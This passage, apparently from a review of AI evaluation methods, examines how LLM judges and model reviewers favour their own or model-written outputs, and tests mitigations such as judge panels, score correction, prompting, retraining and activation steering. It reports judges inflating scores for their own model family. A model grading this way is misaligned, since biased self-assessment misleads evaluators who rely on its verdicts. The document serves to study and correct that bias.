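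Developers also use their own models in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports the company's pre-release tests, including those for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post praises the card's openness about its limits and does not argue that the model is unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about an earlier card in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writing that most of it was Claude doing the evaluating.

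A developer may have good reasons to use its own models as judges. They may be the strongest judges it can use, and it may not want to send a competitor an unreleased model's answers, especially answers about weapons or security flaws. It could still have an outside model grade a sample of the less sensitive answers and publish how often the verdicts differ. The organisers of a benchmark with several judges can recompute the results leaving out one model family at a time. When Awuni and colleagues did this with their four families, between 2.2% and 13.4% of pairwise outcomes changed, depending on the family removed.

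## Using several judges and correcting their scores

Journals and conferences send a paper to several reviewers partly so that no single reviewer's bias determines whether it is accepted. An evaluator can use several judge models for the same reason, and this works as long as their biases differ. If the judges all make the same mistake, adding more judges like them won't correct it, and the evaluator needs another way to find it.

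### What averaging removes

Suppose a model's answers deserve 60 points out of 100, and three judges give them 68, 59 and 62. All three judges add 3 points because they favor the polished style. Their separate errors are +5, −4 and −1. The average score is 63 because the separate errors cancel out but the shared 3 points remain.

More generally, let *s* be the shared error and σ the standard deviation of the judges' own errors. If those errors are independent and centred on zero, the average of *k* judges has

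$$\text{expected squared error} = s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

With *s* = 3 and σ = 4, the typical error is 5 points for one judge, 3.6 for four and 3.2 for sixteen, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 3.

Peer review gets some of this averaging automatically, because the reviewers change from paper to paper. A reviewer who favours one school of thought affects only the few papers they read, whereas a single judge model may grade every answer in a benchmark. If that model adds 4 points to its own answers, grading 10,000 answers instead of 100 makes its scores less noisy but doesn't remove the 4 points. An evaluator can do what peer review does by giving each answer to a judge chosen at random from a set. Over many answers, the average bias is the same as if every judge graded everything, with a fraction of the grading, but each individual verdict is less reliable.

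If one of the models being graded is also a judge, averaging the judges' scores reduces its self-preference but doesn't remove it. A judge that adds 6 points to its own answers still adds 1.2 points to the average of five judges. A majority vote can do better, because one biased vote matters only when the other judges are almost evenly split. Suppose a judge passes 40% of its own answers that should fail, the other four judges pass 10% of any model's such answers, and their errors are independent. A majority of the five then passes 2.3% of the judge's own failing answers. If all five judges pass 10% of an unrelated model's failing answers, the majority passes 0.9% of them. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 1.5, but the panel is still 2.7 times as likely to pass a failing answer from its own member as one from the unrelated model.

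### Panels of five families

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, each from a different family, on their two benchmarks with ground truth. The table shows the results for code. The first column of figures gives the ratio from the earlier section on testing, which compares how often a judge passes its own failures with how often it passes those of unrelated models. The second gives the same ratio when the panel decides.

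| Model whose failures are being graded | Ratio when it judges alone | Ratio when the panel votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The first four ratios fell significantly. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, the panel was at least as accurate as its members, but the changes in the ratios were small enough to be due to chance. The largest change was in GPT-5's ratio, which fell from 1.5 to 1.1.

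The panel's ratios can reflect how hard a model's bugs are to spot as well as bias. The panel was less than half as likely to pass Gemma's and Llama's failures as those of unrelated models, although nothing suggests that its members are prejudiced against those two. Gemma's and Llama's bugs are probably easier to spot than GPT-5's, which are in the comparison group. Similarly, the remaining ratio of 4.2 for GPT-5 may mostly reflect bugs that every judge finds hard to see. Whatever the cause, GPT-5 would still receive more undeserved credit than its rivals.

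The judges make some of the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at items that all the generators had failed, so any pass from a judge was an error. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is about 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.15 for code and 0.31 for instructions, although the second figure comes from only 60 items. The example above is therefore too optimistic in assuming that judges make errors independently.

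It is unclear why the panel worked. Pombal and colleagues analyzed all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, and they credit mainly the inclusion of accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, the variety of model families. But their analysis averages the ratios each panel's members had when judging alone and does not use the panel's votes, so it cannot show which panels reduce bias. Panels with more accurate members also had higher average ratios, the opposite of what one would expect if accuracy reduced self-preference. This is probably due largely to GPT-5, which was the most accurate judge of code and had the highest ratio.

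### A panel for image captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models each caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for reference and once without.

The researchers first put the twelve judges' scores on a common scale to remove differences in strictness. For each model's captions, they calculated how many standard deviations the model's own score lay above the average of all the judges. Every model scored its own captions above the average. Without reference captions, the gap ranged from 0.86 to 3.03 standard deviations.

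This measure shows how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds. A small inflation produces a high figure if the other judges agree closely, and one outlier among them can keep the figure low even when the inflation is larger. For example, Qwen2.5-VL's figure with reference captions was only 0.49, but it rose to 0.93 when the researchers removed LLaVA-1.5, a judge that had given Qwen's captions unusually low scores.

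Koyama and colleagues then built a panel by adding one judge at a time. The last two columns show how well each panel's scores agreed with human ratings on two sets of captions, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, multiplied by 100.

| Judges | Self-preference figure | Agreement with people, Nebula | Agreement with people, Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
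| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| Adding Eagle2 | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Adding LLaVA-OneVision | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| Adding DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| Adding Qwen2.5-VL | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| Adding Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.42 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

The panel of two showed more self-preference than GPT-4o alone because it added InternVL2.5, which had the strongest self-preference of all twelve judges. Larger panels did better, but the improvement was uneven as panels grew. The researchers favoured the panel of five because its measured self-preference was closest to zero, so part of its advantage may be luck. Compared with GPT-4o alone, its agreement with people was slightly higher on one set of captions and 2.5 points lower on the other.

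The researchers weighted the judges' scores instead of simply averaging them, choosing the weights to match human ratings of about 26,000 captions. Those ratings may have helped as much as the extra judges did, and many evaluators have no comparable ratings.

### Moving judges towards the consensus

Instead of combining the judges' verdicts, an evaluator can try to correct each judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, presented a method for doing this at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It builds on Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

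$$\text{change in rating} = K \times (\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the two models' current ratings. An unexpected win therefore earns more points than an expected one. *K* is normally fixed, at 32 in this study.

UDA uses a small neural network to choose *K* for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. The network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can give less weight to a vote for an answer that resembles the judge's own. The researchers trained it without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all judges.

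Ten models served as both contestants and judges. After their scores were corrected, the judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new questions for which people had given their preferences. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 21% lower to 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher.

However, averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator who had run all ten would have done better to use the average. UDA might still be useful to someone who trains it once and can later run only one judge, but the study used the same ten judges throughout, so it does not show how well the correction works for a new one.

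Another result shows why agreement between judges is a poor sign of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the judge's own answer from the network, the judges agreed with each other even more than under the full method, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, worse than with no correction. The researchers call this a "false consensus".

A judge that was right when the others were wrong also loses accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this cost but do not report its average size. They illustrate the idea behind the method with a simplified formula:

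$$\text{new error} = \alpha \times \text{judge's error} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{average error}$$

Moving judges' scores towards the consensus, like averaging them, reduces only the errors that differ between judges. Suppose four judges overrate a model by 0, 60, 60 and 80 points, an average of 50. If α is 0.4, each judge keeps 40% of its distance from the average, and the errors become 30, 54, 54 and 62. The judge that was right now overrates the model by 30 points, and the total error is still 200 points. If the errors had been −60, 0, 0 and +60, the average would have been zero and the total error, ignoring signs, would have fallen from 120 to 48 points.

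A conference would run the same risk if it automatically moved every outlying score towards the average, because the lone critic may be the only reviewer who found the flaw in a proof. An evaluator who uses a correction like UDA should keep the original verdicts and read some of the cases where one judge disagreed with the rest.

### A preference that judges share

Judge models may share a bias toward text written by models. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laurito and colleagues tested five models, which chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones far more often than people did. The models also chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% to 76% of the time, while people chose them 29% of the time.

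A panel of these five models would reproduce the preference however the evaluator weighted their votes. Its average for GPT-4's product descriptions would be at least 77%, compared with 36% for people. Agreement among the five models is therefore weak evidence of what people would choose. The models were not necessarily wrong, since the model-written descriptions may have been more informative.

This shared taste is much larger than any preference models have for their own text. Żatuchin calculated an own-model premium of only 1.9 percentage points from the same data, while models and people differed by 41 to 59 points on GPT-4's product descriptions.

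Żatuchin tested whether the premium could be due to chance by reassigning which judge counted as each writer's "self" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these arrangements produced a premium at least as large as the actual one (p = 0.14). The premium was +1.3 points for products, −1.0 for research papers and +5.4 for films, and none of these was statistically significant.

Żatuchin also shows how a large number of verdicts can mislead. Treating the 21,828 choices as independent would have produced a highly significant premium. But repeated runs of the same judge on the same writer's text sometimes gave quite different results. In one case the share moved from 54% to 70%, partly because the judge often failed to give a valid answer. There were only 25 combinations of judge and writer for each type of text, and collecting more verdicts from the same five models would have helped much less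 than adding models.

The same method gave a much larger premium, 14.8 points, in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues. Models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. A model's own passage contains claims the model would already make, so the premium may reflect agreement with those claims rather than a preference for the passage's style. It also seems to be partly a family effect, since models relied almost as heavily on passages written by related models.

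If all the judges prefer model-written text, this does not necessarily distort a ranking of models, because every model may benefit equally. The preference matters more when models are compared with people, or when people have edited some of the answers.

### Model reviewers and model-written papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared research papers written by people with papers written by models. The human papers were 100 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations. For each one, DeepSeek models wrote a paper from the same keywords. In an updated version of the study, three recent models reviewed both sets on a scale from 1 to 10, and papers that averaged at least 6 were accepted.

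| Reviewer | Average score, human-written | Average score, model-written | Accepted, human-written | Accepted, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers favored the model-written papers, so a panel of the three would still have given those papers an extra 0.21 points. The advantage was larger with GPT-5.5 than with the DeepSeek reviewer, even though DeepSeek models had written the papers. This looks more like a preference the reviewers share than a preference for papers from their own model family.

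The model-written papers might really have been better, so the researchers asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to compare 15 pairs without knowing who had written which paper. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the model-written one in 10, with three ties. A margin of 17 to 10 could be chance. The researchers had also chosen the 15 pairs in which the model reviewers' scores gave the model-written paper the largest lead, and extreme scores are the most likely to contain large errors. People might have agreed with the model reviewers more often on a random sample.

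A better reason to doubt the scores is that all three reviewers accepted more than half of the model-written papers, even though the researchers had not run the experiments described in them. To save money, the researchers had the models predict the results instead, and they limited the claimed improvements to those in the matching human-written papers.

Li, Gu and colleagues found that the three reviewers also shared a preference for papers about new methods over papers about the failures and risks of models. When human reviewers had given both kinds of paper the same scores, the three reviewers scored the papers about failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Averaging the three reviewers' scores would not remove this gap either.

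Model reviewers can also differ greatly in strictness. The organisers of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers in which AI systems had done much of the work, describe its reviewing in Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Three models each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.48.

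Because every reviewer scored every paper, Gemini's tendency to give higher scores could not by itself change the papers' ranking. But only the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went on to a human expert. If Gemini had scored as low as the other two reviewers did on average, every paper's average would have been about 0.5 points lower, and fewer would have passed.

On those 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. Averaging the three models' scores equally may therefore have been less accurate than using GPT-5's alone. The human experts did not read the papers that the models had rejected, so nobody knows how many good ones the models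 missed. The conference also had no human-written papers for comparison, so its results cannot show whether the reviewers favoured model-written work.

### When the order is useful but the level is not

People who overrate all their own work may still know which piece is best. At NeurIPS 2021, authors greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance, but such errors matter less if a conference only asks authors to rank their papers. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), by Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a way to use that ranking.

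Authors with several submissions rank them from best to worst. The method, called the Isotonic Mechanism, then changes the reviewers' scores *y* as little as possible to fit that ranking:

$$\text{choose } r_1,\ldots,r_n \text{ to minimise } \sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2, \text{ with no paper scoring below one the author ranked lower}$$

Suppose four papers receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but their author thinks the third is better than the second. The method replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, which gives 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The total is still 22, so authors cannot gain by thinking highly of all their papers. Su proved that, under certain assumptions about what authors want, ranking their papers truthfully is their best strategy.

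In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the method with 1,342 rankings of 2,592 submissions. For each paper, they adjusted one randomly chosen review score and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The average squared difference was 2.57 before the adjustment and 2.02 after, a reduction of 21%.

The rankings were only mildly informative. The papers that authors ranked highest averaged 4.80, and those they ranked lowest averaged 4.50. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from what authors know. If two papers are about equally good, replacing two noisy scores with their average reduces the error whichever paper the author prefers. A comparison with random rankings would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of authors'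 knowledge.

The rankings in that experiment also had no consequences. If they did, a professor might move a student's paper up the list, or help a borderline paper by ranking it above one certain to be accepted. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, discuss these risks and report that ICML 2026 was using adjusted scores in its decisions. As of May, they expected to publish results later in the year.

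These experiments involved only human authors. To apply the method to a model, an evaluator could take scores from unrelated judges and adjust them to fit the model's own ranking of its answers. This could help the evaluator choose among several answers by the same model or decide which ones to check. It would not improve a leaderboard, because the adjustment leaves each model's average score unchanged.

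Whether a model's ranking is informative would depend on the task. In the experiments on self-attribution bias, models judging code in a new conversation nearly always rated a working patch above a broken one. But a model that has misunderstood a question may rank its wrong answer first.

### What only an outside check can catch

To find the errors that judges share, an evaluator has to compare their verdicts with evidence that does not come from a judge model. For code, program tests can provide this evidence, and they were needed to discover that the panel of five was still too generous to GPT-5.

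Some claims in written work are also easy to check automatically. The Agents4Science organisers searched the web for every submission's references and flagged those they could not find. Of the 253 papers, 142 had at least one flagged reference. The search may have missed some real works, but the check does not depend on whether a reviewer found the paper convincing.

For tasks without such tests, an evaluator can mix in answers with known errors and count how many the panel passes. Real mistakes from earlier evaluations are better for this than invented ones, which may be too obvious. The mistakes should come from several models, since a panel may spot one model's errors more reliably than another's.

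Many tasks, such as giving helpful advice, have no known answers. There the evaluator can ask people to grade a random sample and use it to correct the panel's score:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{panel's average on all answers} - (\text{panel's average on sample} - \text{people's average on sample})$$

Suppose the panel gives a model an average of 7.4 out of 10 over 5,000 answers. On a sample of 200 of them, the panel's average is 7.3 and the human graders' average is 6.9, a difference of 0.4. The corrected score is 7.4 − 0.4 = 7.0. If the difference between the two scores for each answer has a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.2 points. With a sample of 50, it would be about 0.4, as large as the correction.

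Each model in a ranking needs its own sample of human-graded answers, because the panel may overrate some models more than others. With ten models and 200 answers from each, people would have to grade 2,000 answers, which is a lot of work but less than grading all 50,000.

The sample sent to people must include answers on which the judges agreed, not only disputed ones, because the judges may all have made the same mistake. Disagreement can still be a useful signal, since Pombal and colleagues found on IFEval that removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference.

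People have biases too, so they should grade without knowing who wrote an answer. Medical and legal answers need graders with the relevant training, but even experts can judge only what they are shown. A careful reader of the model-written papers in *LLM-REVal* could not have been sure that the experiments had never taken place without asking for the code and data and running the experiments themselves.

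## Declarations, warnings, penalties and retraining

Journals also try to change how reviewers behave, by asking them to declare their interests, publishing their reviews and banning those who abuse their position. Some of these safeguards work only if the reviewer worries about the consequences. Others only require someone to check past reviews, so they could work just as well when the reviewer is a model.

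### How a reviewer got away with asking for 35 citations

The journal *Bioinformatics* banned a reviewer who had asked authors to add an average of 35 citations per review. About 90% were to the reviewer's own papers, and the rest were to papers that cited the reviewer extensively and had the reviewer's name in the title. Wren, Valencia and Kelso write in *Reviewer-coerced citation* (2019) that the wording of the reviews strongly suggested the reviewer's recommendation depended on these citations.

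The reviewer probably continued for so long because nobody saw the pattern. Reviews are anonymous and scattered across editors and journals, and one excessive request rarely seems serious enough to justify an accusation. The ban covers only one journal. Wren and colleagues believe the reviewer did the same at other journals and will probably continue, but they felt obliged to protect the reviewer's anonymity. They propose that journals record whether each review asks for citations to the reviewer's own work, so editors can see how often a reviewer does this.

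According to Barnett, F1000 now stops reviewers from publishing a review with three or more citations to their own articles. If a reviewer insists, F1000 examines the request, and it declines the review if the citations are inappropriate and the reviewer refuses to remove them. A reviewer can still avoid the check by asking for only two such citations.

Some researchers propose that reviewers declare such requests to the editor. Barnett suggests that software could also flag them, which would not depend on the reviewer's honesty.

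Open review is meant to discourage unjustified requests by making them public. But Barnett checked a random sample of 200 open reviews and found that they averaged only 1.2 views a year. A reviewer who expects so few readers has little reason to worry about their opinions.

### When declaring a conflict makes advice worse

Declarations can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which students estimated the value of coins in six jars. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. Estimators saw each jar from a distance for about ten seconds and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. The jars held an average of $18.16 each.

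| Advisers earned more if the estimate was | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and estimators knew this | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| Too high, and estimators did not know this | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| Too high, and estimators knew this | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4.00, but the gap between advice and estimates grew by only about $2.50. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. The average estimate in the last row is almost exactly right only because the inflated advice offset a general tendency to guess too low, and individual estimates were further from the truth.

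A second experiment, with house prices, largely avoided that problem. Advisers who wanted an accurate estimate suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 if it was secret and $255,000 if they had to disclose it. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, *The Limits of Transparency*, 2011).

One explanation is that a disclosure makes advisers feel free to exaggerate because they have warned the other person. In a follow-up study, people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, but the evidence for this is mixed, since some advisers became more restrained.

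Disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose between a payment scheme that rewarded accurate estimates and one that rewarded inflated ones. When advisers could keep their choice secret, 63% took the conflicted scheme, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Among the people they advised, the share who gave an accurate estimate was 14% without disclosure and 35% with it.

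Other experiments found that disclosure reduces bias when people can punish bad advice. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A reviewer who sincerely overrates related work is harder to catch and may see no reason to change.

A judge model does not choose which answers it grades, so it cannot avoid a conflict of interest, but the evaluator can by choosing a different judge. If evaluators react as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers did, requiring them to publish which model judged which would lead more of them to choose judges unrelated to the models being graded. The declaration should go to readers of the results but not into the judge's prompt, where it would act as an authorship label and could change the scores.

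### Telling a judge to be fair

For a model, the equivalent of a warning is an instruction in the prompt. Khullar and colleagues found that phrases such as "judge this fairly" made little difference, but they tried them only on work in the user's turn, where self-attribution bias was not expected. Their result therefore doesn't show whether instructions can reduce the bias. They also found that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce it.

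Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested a more direct warning. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, compare its own one-sentence news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. They warned it that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, and told it to choose its own summary only if that summary was objectively better. Three other models decided by majority vote which summary was better.

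The warning changed none of the judge's undeserved votes for itself. The researchers also report that it changed 100% of the deserved ones, which would be very strange. That figure may instead be the share of votes that stayed the same, in which case the warning had almost no effect.

A judge can follow a warning about bias only if it can identify which of its preferences are biased. If it misreads an article the same way when writing its summary and when judging, its own summary will still look objectively better to it.

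### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried changing the judge's task instead. They first measured self-preference in 20 models, using answers to 100 general requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

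Each judge compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. It also compared pairs of other models' answers, in which the researchers had picked one answer beforehand as the target. They defined bias as

$$\text{bias} = \text{share of pairs where it chose its own answer both times} - \text{share where it chose the target both times}$$

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. The table shows six of the judges. The last column gives their accuracy on 100 easier pairs, in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other.

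| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Bias | Accuracy on easier pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points | 84% |

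Some differences are slightly off because of rounding. Llama 3.2 3B seems unbiased only because it almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. Thirteen of the 20 judges were at least 80% accurate on the easier pairs. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured other models by more than 8 points, and three were within 8 points either way. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an accurate judge is unbiased, or that a biased judge favours itself.

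Yang and colleagues subtract the target's share to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but this does not fully remove them. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will often choose its own answer because it is longer. The target is the shorter answer about as often as the longer one, so its share does not rise. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a difference in preferences between the judge and the two models that decided which answers were equal. The study also does not separate self-preference from a preference for the judge's family.

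The paper's breakdown by type of task is unreliable, because it reports one Qwen model's bias on writing tasks as 0.86 in one table and 0.34 in another.

To reduce the bias, the researchers asked judges to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing a winner. Considering each quality separately is meant to make a judge less influenced by a familiar style. Across four judges that strongly favoured themselves, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9, so the average reduction for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The judges remained about as accurate on the easier pairs. Asking them to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

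The researchers describe the final verdict as a majority vote across the five qualities, but their prompt lets the judge output only one letter, so nobody can check whether the judge made five separate choices or followed the majority. An evaluator could ask for all five letters and have software count them. The study did not test the method on judges that favour other models. If the method simply reduces votes for the judge's own answers, it could make those judges' bias worse.

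### Retraining a judge or changing its activations

A penalty deters people because they want to avoid it. Retraining changes a judge model's behavior directly, so it does not depend on the model wanting to avoid anything.

Barzdukas and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give preferred responses and less likely to give rejected ones. They used the verdict of the three other models as the preferred response.

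They also tried steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded them while the judge gave biased and unbiased verdicts, and calculated

$$\text{steering vector} = \text{average activations when unbiased} - \text{average activations when biased}$$

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the judge towards the unbiased verdicts. In a second version, the researchers found the vector by optimisation, using fewer examples. The table shows how many verdicts each method changed, with steering vectors built from prompts that did not name the author.

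| Method | Undeserved votes for itself changed | Deserved votes for itself changed | Correct votes for the other summary changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Steering corrected nearly all the undeserved votes, but it also reversed many of the deserved ones. Suppose a judge votes for itself 100 times and deserves to on 75 of them. After retraining, the number of correct verdicts would be

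$$75 \times (1 - 0.11) + 25 \times 0.49 \approx 79$$

The same calculation gives 34 for the first steering method and 64 for the second. Even retraining would do more harm than good on these votes if fewer than about 18% of them were undeserved. The 49% may also be too high, because the researchers seem to have tested the retrained judge on examples they had used to train it.

A more basic problem is that many of the votes labelled undeserved may have been deserved. When people checked 283 of the three models' majority verdicts, they agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% of the verdicts used to label the judge's vote as biased. In the other 56%, people preferred the judge's own summary. Retraining or steering a judge towards other models' verdicts can therefore replace its bias with theirs.

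The study covered one small model and mainly one task, so other judges may respond differently. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which most evaluators do not have for commercial models.

### Keeping a record and testing judges routinely

An evaluator who publishes results can also publish the model and version that judged each answer, the exact prompt, the order of the answers and every verdict. Readers can then remove verdicts by related judges and recalculate the ranking. *Who Judges Matters* mentions JudgeArena, a tool that makes it easy to swap judges and keeps detailed information about each one. Unlike open peer reviews, these records can be useful even if few people read them, because software can search them for patterns.

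Warning readers that a judge is related to a contestant may not help much. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were warned that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A recalculated ranking gives readers a better figure to use, so they do not have to guess how much to discount the original.

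For AI judges, the equivalent of an automatic flag is a routine test before use. The evaluator can show the judge the same answers with the authorship labels swapped, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* did, and flag it if its scores change by more than a set amount. This only tests how the judge responds to labels, so the evaluator also needs a matched-answer comparison, like the one by Roytburg and colleagues, to look for bias that remains without them.

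The choice of bias measure matters because some measures flag a judge as biased when its answers are just good. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Anthropic's Opus model ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. Opus scored its own answers only 0.02 points higher than the other judges did, although it ranked them about one place higher.

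Excluding a judge that fails such a test does not rely on deterrence. It could also be more effective than a ban by one journal, because every evaluator who uses the same version of the model can act on one published result. But the result may no longer apply after the developer updates the model, so Yang and colleagues recommend testing judges periodically. Each test should include new answers by the current version, because Khullar and colleagues found that a judge can grade another model's work accurately and still be too lenient with its own.
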